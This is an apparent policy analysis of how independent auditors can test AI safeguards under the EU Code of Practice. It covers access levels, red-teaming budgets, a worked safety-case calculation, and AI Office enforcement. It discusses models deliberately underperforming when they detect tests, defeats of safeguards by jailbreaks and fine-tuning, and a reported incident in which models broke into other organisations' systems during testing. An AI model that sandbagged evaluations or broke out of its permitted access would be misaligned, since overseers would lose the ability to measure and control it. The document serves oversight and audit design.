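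How much testing a claim needs depends on what would happen if the safeguard failed. In Appendix 3.3, Samwald and colleagues require broader and deeper tests the more the case for release relies on the safeguard. If a model without safeguards couldn't give a novice useful help with a pathogen, a short test of its filters is enough. If the filters are the only reason the risk is acceptable, the auditor should attack them for weeks.

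### What each kind of access can show

Appendix 3.4 commits developers to giving evaluators "adequate access" to the model. This can include its activations, gradients, raw outputs and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. But the words "as appropriate" qualify most of this list, so a developer can argue that letting evaluators send prompts is enough, though whether it is depends on the claim being checked.

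| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | That a jailbreak works, or that a stated team failed to find one in the service customers use | Which safeguard stopped the team, and what the model could do without it |
| Internal access to the developer's systems | How much each safeguard contributes, how close failed attacks came, and what the helpful-only version can do | Whether safeguards survive changes to the weights, unless the developer also allows fine-tuning |
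| Full weights | Whether fine-tuning, abliteration or relearning defeats a safeguard built into the model | How well the filters, account bans and monitoring on the developer's servers work |

A successful jailbreak disproves a claim whatever access the tester had, but a failed search for jailbreaks is much better evidence when the tester could see inside the system. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and 200 attacks fail (all figures are invented). An auditor who can only send prompts sees 200 blocked requests, while one who can also read the scores might notice that 30 of them fell between 0.50 and 0.55, which suggests that a slightly better attack would get through.

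For a hosted model, internal access is usually the most useful, and the auditor needs the weights only to check claims about theft or fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, the auditor needs the weights before release, because afterwards the developer can do little about the findings. Handing over a copy creates a new opportunity for theft, and Appendix 3.4 tells developers to take security measures against such risks. The auditor can avoid this problem by running fine-tuning attacks on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. The Code already lists both arrangements for researchers who test a model after release.

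Evaluators also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods, and this has to cover designing, debugging and running the tests and analysing the results. Three people working full-time for 20 days have 480 hours, which is the jailbreaking team's whole budget in the earlier illustration. An audit of that length could not test the claim and still have time for the other work. The attacker budget in the claim should determine how long the audit lasts.

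### Measuring the model without its safeguards

An auditor who tests only the safeguarded version can't tell whether the filter is strong or the model has very little knowledge. Measure 7.3 therefore requires the developer's report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning after evaluators have drawn out as much of its ability as they can.

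A low score on this test can have an unintentional cause, such as a software fault or some leftover refusals, and Appendix 3.4 calls for enough engineering support to find such problems. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. The Code's glossary counts this as deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise the risk of it. Such deception would be especially misleading at this stage because it would make the model look harmless and its safeguards unnecessary.

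To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, auditors can fine-tune it on correct answers to some questions and see whether its score jumps on unrelated ones, as in the relearning tests for unlearned models. They can also disguise test questions as ordinary work, or read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. A model that keeps such remarks out of its written reasoning would pass the last check, so clean results reduce the suspicion but don't remove it. A model that recognises tests could also distort the later safeguard results, since it may refuse more often in a test than it would with a customer.

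### Attacking the safeguarded version

The auditor now asks the safeguarded version the same questions and scores the answers by the same standard. Under Appendix 3.3, testers should consider whether safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The auditor can check that the filters run on every route into the model, including the developer's app and its partners' servers. The auditor can also rerun every reported jailbreak, and compare the hours needed to find a new one with the hours needed for earlier versions.

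Under Appendix 3.5, developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's prompts and the model's answers without permission, if doing so would undermine the evaluation. This keeps the developer from training against the auditor's attacks. However, account bans and monitoring across conversations work only if the developer analyses the traffic. An auditor who wants to test these safeguards has to let the developer analyse some prompts, and should keep a separate secret set for all other tests.

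### A safety case from evidence to conclusion

The example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turns red teamers' hours into an estimate of risk. The version below is much simpler, and all its figures are invented. A developer claims that releasing a hosted model will lead to at most one additional successful biological attack by a novice every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The calculation is:

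added successes per year = serious attempts per year × share of novices who get past the safeguards × added chance of success with the model's full help

1. Specialists in terrorism estimate that novices make 200 serious attempts a year.
2. A study with the helpful-only version suggests that its help raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 successes a year, four times the limit. The case therefore depends on the safeguards.
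3. Ten red teamers attack the safeguarded version for 100 hours each, including penalty time for accounts that the developer would have banned. The specialists think few novices would persist for longer. One red teamer gets most of the answers, so the best estimate is that 10% of novices would too. That gives 0.02 added successes a year, which is within the limit.
4. One success among ten red teamers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to about 39%. At that share the model would add 0.08 successes a year, which is over the limit. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for uncertainty, so the auditor rejects the case for now.
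5. Twenty more red teamers try and all fail. With one success among 30, the upper bound falls to about 15%, or 0.03 added successes a year, and the auditor accepts the case.

Agreeing on 30 red teamers at the start would have been better, because a developer who keeps adding testers until the results support the claim may succeed by chance.

The case still has weak points. Red teaming measures only the share who get past the safeguards, and the number of attempts is an expert guess. If there were 400 attempts instead of 200, the upper estimate would be 0.06 and the case would fail. The red teamers are probably better at jailbreaking than most novices, which makes the estimate cautious. But a public universal jailbreak lets every novice through until the developer fixes it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the case holds only if public jailbreaks work for no more than about 43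 days a year in total.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer's report to state the conditions under which the case for release would fail. These should include a limit on the number of days per year that public universal jailbreaks work. Outsiders can check a condition such as "Public universal jailbreaks have worked for more than 43 days this year."

### What the AI Office and the public get to see

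The developer's report to the AI Office must describe each safeguard and its limitations, include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how evaluators scored them. For every relevant evaluation, it must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples illustrate the test but are a poor check on the scoring. If the developer had scored 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would contain no scoring errors 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 29 would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

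The developer has to include any available reports by outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office should get the full report by the time the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after the model goes on sale, provided it promptly submits an interim report with the justification.

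Everyone else gets a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. They have good reason to hide a working jailbreak or a classifier's threshold. Publishing the attacker budget, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the over-refusal rate seems less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders can't judge the result without those figures.

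### Testing again after changes and after release

Measure 7.6 requires a new report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for release. Examples include new abilities, access to more tools, a serious incident, and any of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new report before releasing the change.

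Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and resources available to it have not changed. That exception suits capabilities better than safeguards, since an unchanged filter can become less effective as attackers learn to beat it. The general duty to update still applies if the developer knows of the new attacks, but the developer may not know of them if nobody has looked. A six-part requirement with its own expiry date would cover this case. After a small change to a classifier, the auditor can rerun the old jailbreaks and a sample of harmless requests, and run a full campaign only for a new model or a redesigned safeguard.

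Outside researchers can find attacks between audits. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing applicants. They promise not to train on the researchers' tests without permission and not to retaliate by legal or technical means, which would presumably include closing an account.

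Researchers lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. That six weeks should be enough to fix most jailbreaks in a hosted model, but waiting achieves much less for an open-weight model because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a signatory could admit very few and argue that it had complied.

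### When developers can do without outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluations before release, with two exceptions. Under one of them, a developer may release without an evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reliability of this exception therefore depends on how well the benchmarks measure the risk.

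In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk. They had a language model classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, after checking its judgments against human labels on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else on the Code's list. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

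These figures partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Nearly 90% of the questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety. Their six benchmarks also leave out SecureBio's biology tests, which, according to their own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use. The study is good evidence that well-known general benchmarks reveal little about the Code's main risks, but it doesn't show that developers have nothing better. An auditor should reject a claim to be "similarly safe" that relies on general benchmarks, and can cite the Code's word "relevant" as grounds.

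### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission can itself evaluate a model before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or EUR 15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has applied since 10 August. It covers the technical means by which providers must grant access and the selection of independent experts.

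On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A company that doesn't answer receives another request and then risks a fine.

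The most serious inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in sandboxes the models can't break out of, which an auditor could test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

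Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code's first recital supports a broad reading, since signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before a model goes on sale. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it interprets. If the exemption applies, an auditor relying on the Act could examine the safeguards on a finished product but not the sandbox that held the model during training.

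Requests for information don't show what the AI Office will accept as "sufficiently robust". Developers may have to wait for a formal decision to find out.

In the United States, the clearest example of pre-release testing is the early access that Anthropic promised government partners after the Fable 5 shutdown. The threat of renewed export controls gives Anthropic a strong incentive to cooperate. But without a minimum standard for the safeguards, a tester could attack a model for weeks and still have no agreed way to decide whether it passed.

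### Independence, capacity and levels of assurance

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Yet the developer appoints the evaluator and often pays for the work. An auditor with many clients may not depend on any one fee, but an auditor that earns half its income from a single developer will find it hard to fail that developer's model. The Code doesn't specify how much income from one developer counts as dependence. The AI Office has discussed the matter with experts at a workshop, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on that discussion.

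One remedy is to cap the share of income an auditor may receive from any one developer, and to fix the fee before testing so that it doesn't depend on the result. A stronger remedy is for a regulator to choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. This removes most of the pressure to please the client, although the regulator then has to know which auditors are competent.

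The AI Office may not have enough auditors to run these tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The earlier example of 30 red teams would take 14,400 hours, which is nearly a quarter of the unit's annual working time if each person works 1,700 hours a year. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but most of them have other jobs, so they can advise on a red-teaming campaign more easily than they can run one.

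In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight. Developers know the most about current attacks and defences, but they also have the most to gain from a low pass mark. They are therefore better placed to design the test methods than to decide what counts as passing.

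With so few auditors, regulators could reserve the most demanding audits for the models that need them. The levels below illustrate how to grade audits.

| Level | Who tests, and with what access | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tests; an outsider reviews the records | The developer carried out the tests it describes |
| 2 | An outsider repeats the tests and adds new attacks, using prompts only | The service withstood a stated team for a stated time |
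| 3 | An independent auditor has internal access and the helpful-only version, and designs the attacks | The safeguards, and not a lack of ability, account for the result |
| 4 | As level 3, with several teams chosen by the regulator, fine-tuning where the claim covers it, and continued access after release | The remaining risk is within the limit, with a stated margin, until the expiry date |

The abilities of a model's helpful-only version should determine which audit level the model needs, in line with the rule in Appendix 3.3 that testing should be deeper where more depends on the safeguard. Someone other than the developer has to check the measurement of those abilities even at level 1, because a developer that underestimates them would otherwise qualify for the easiest audit.
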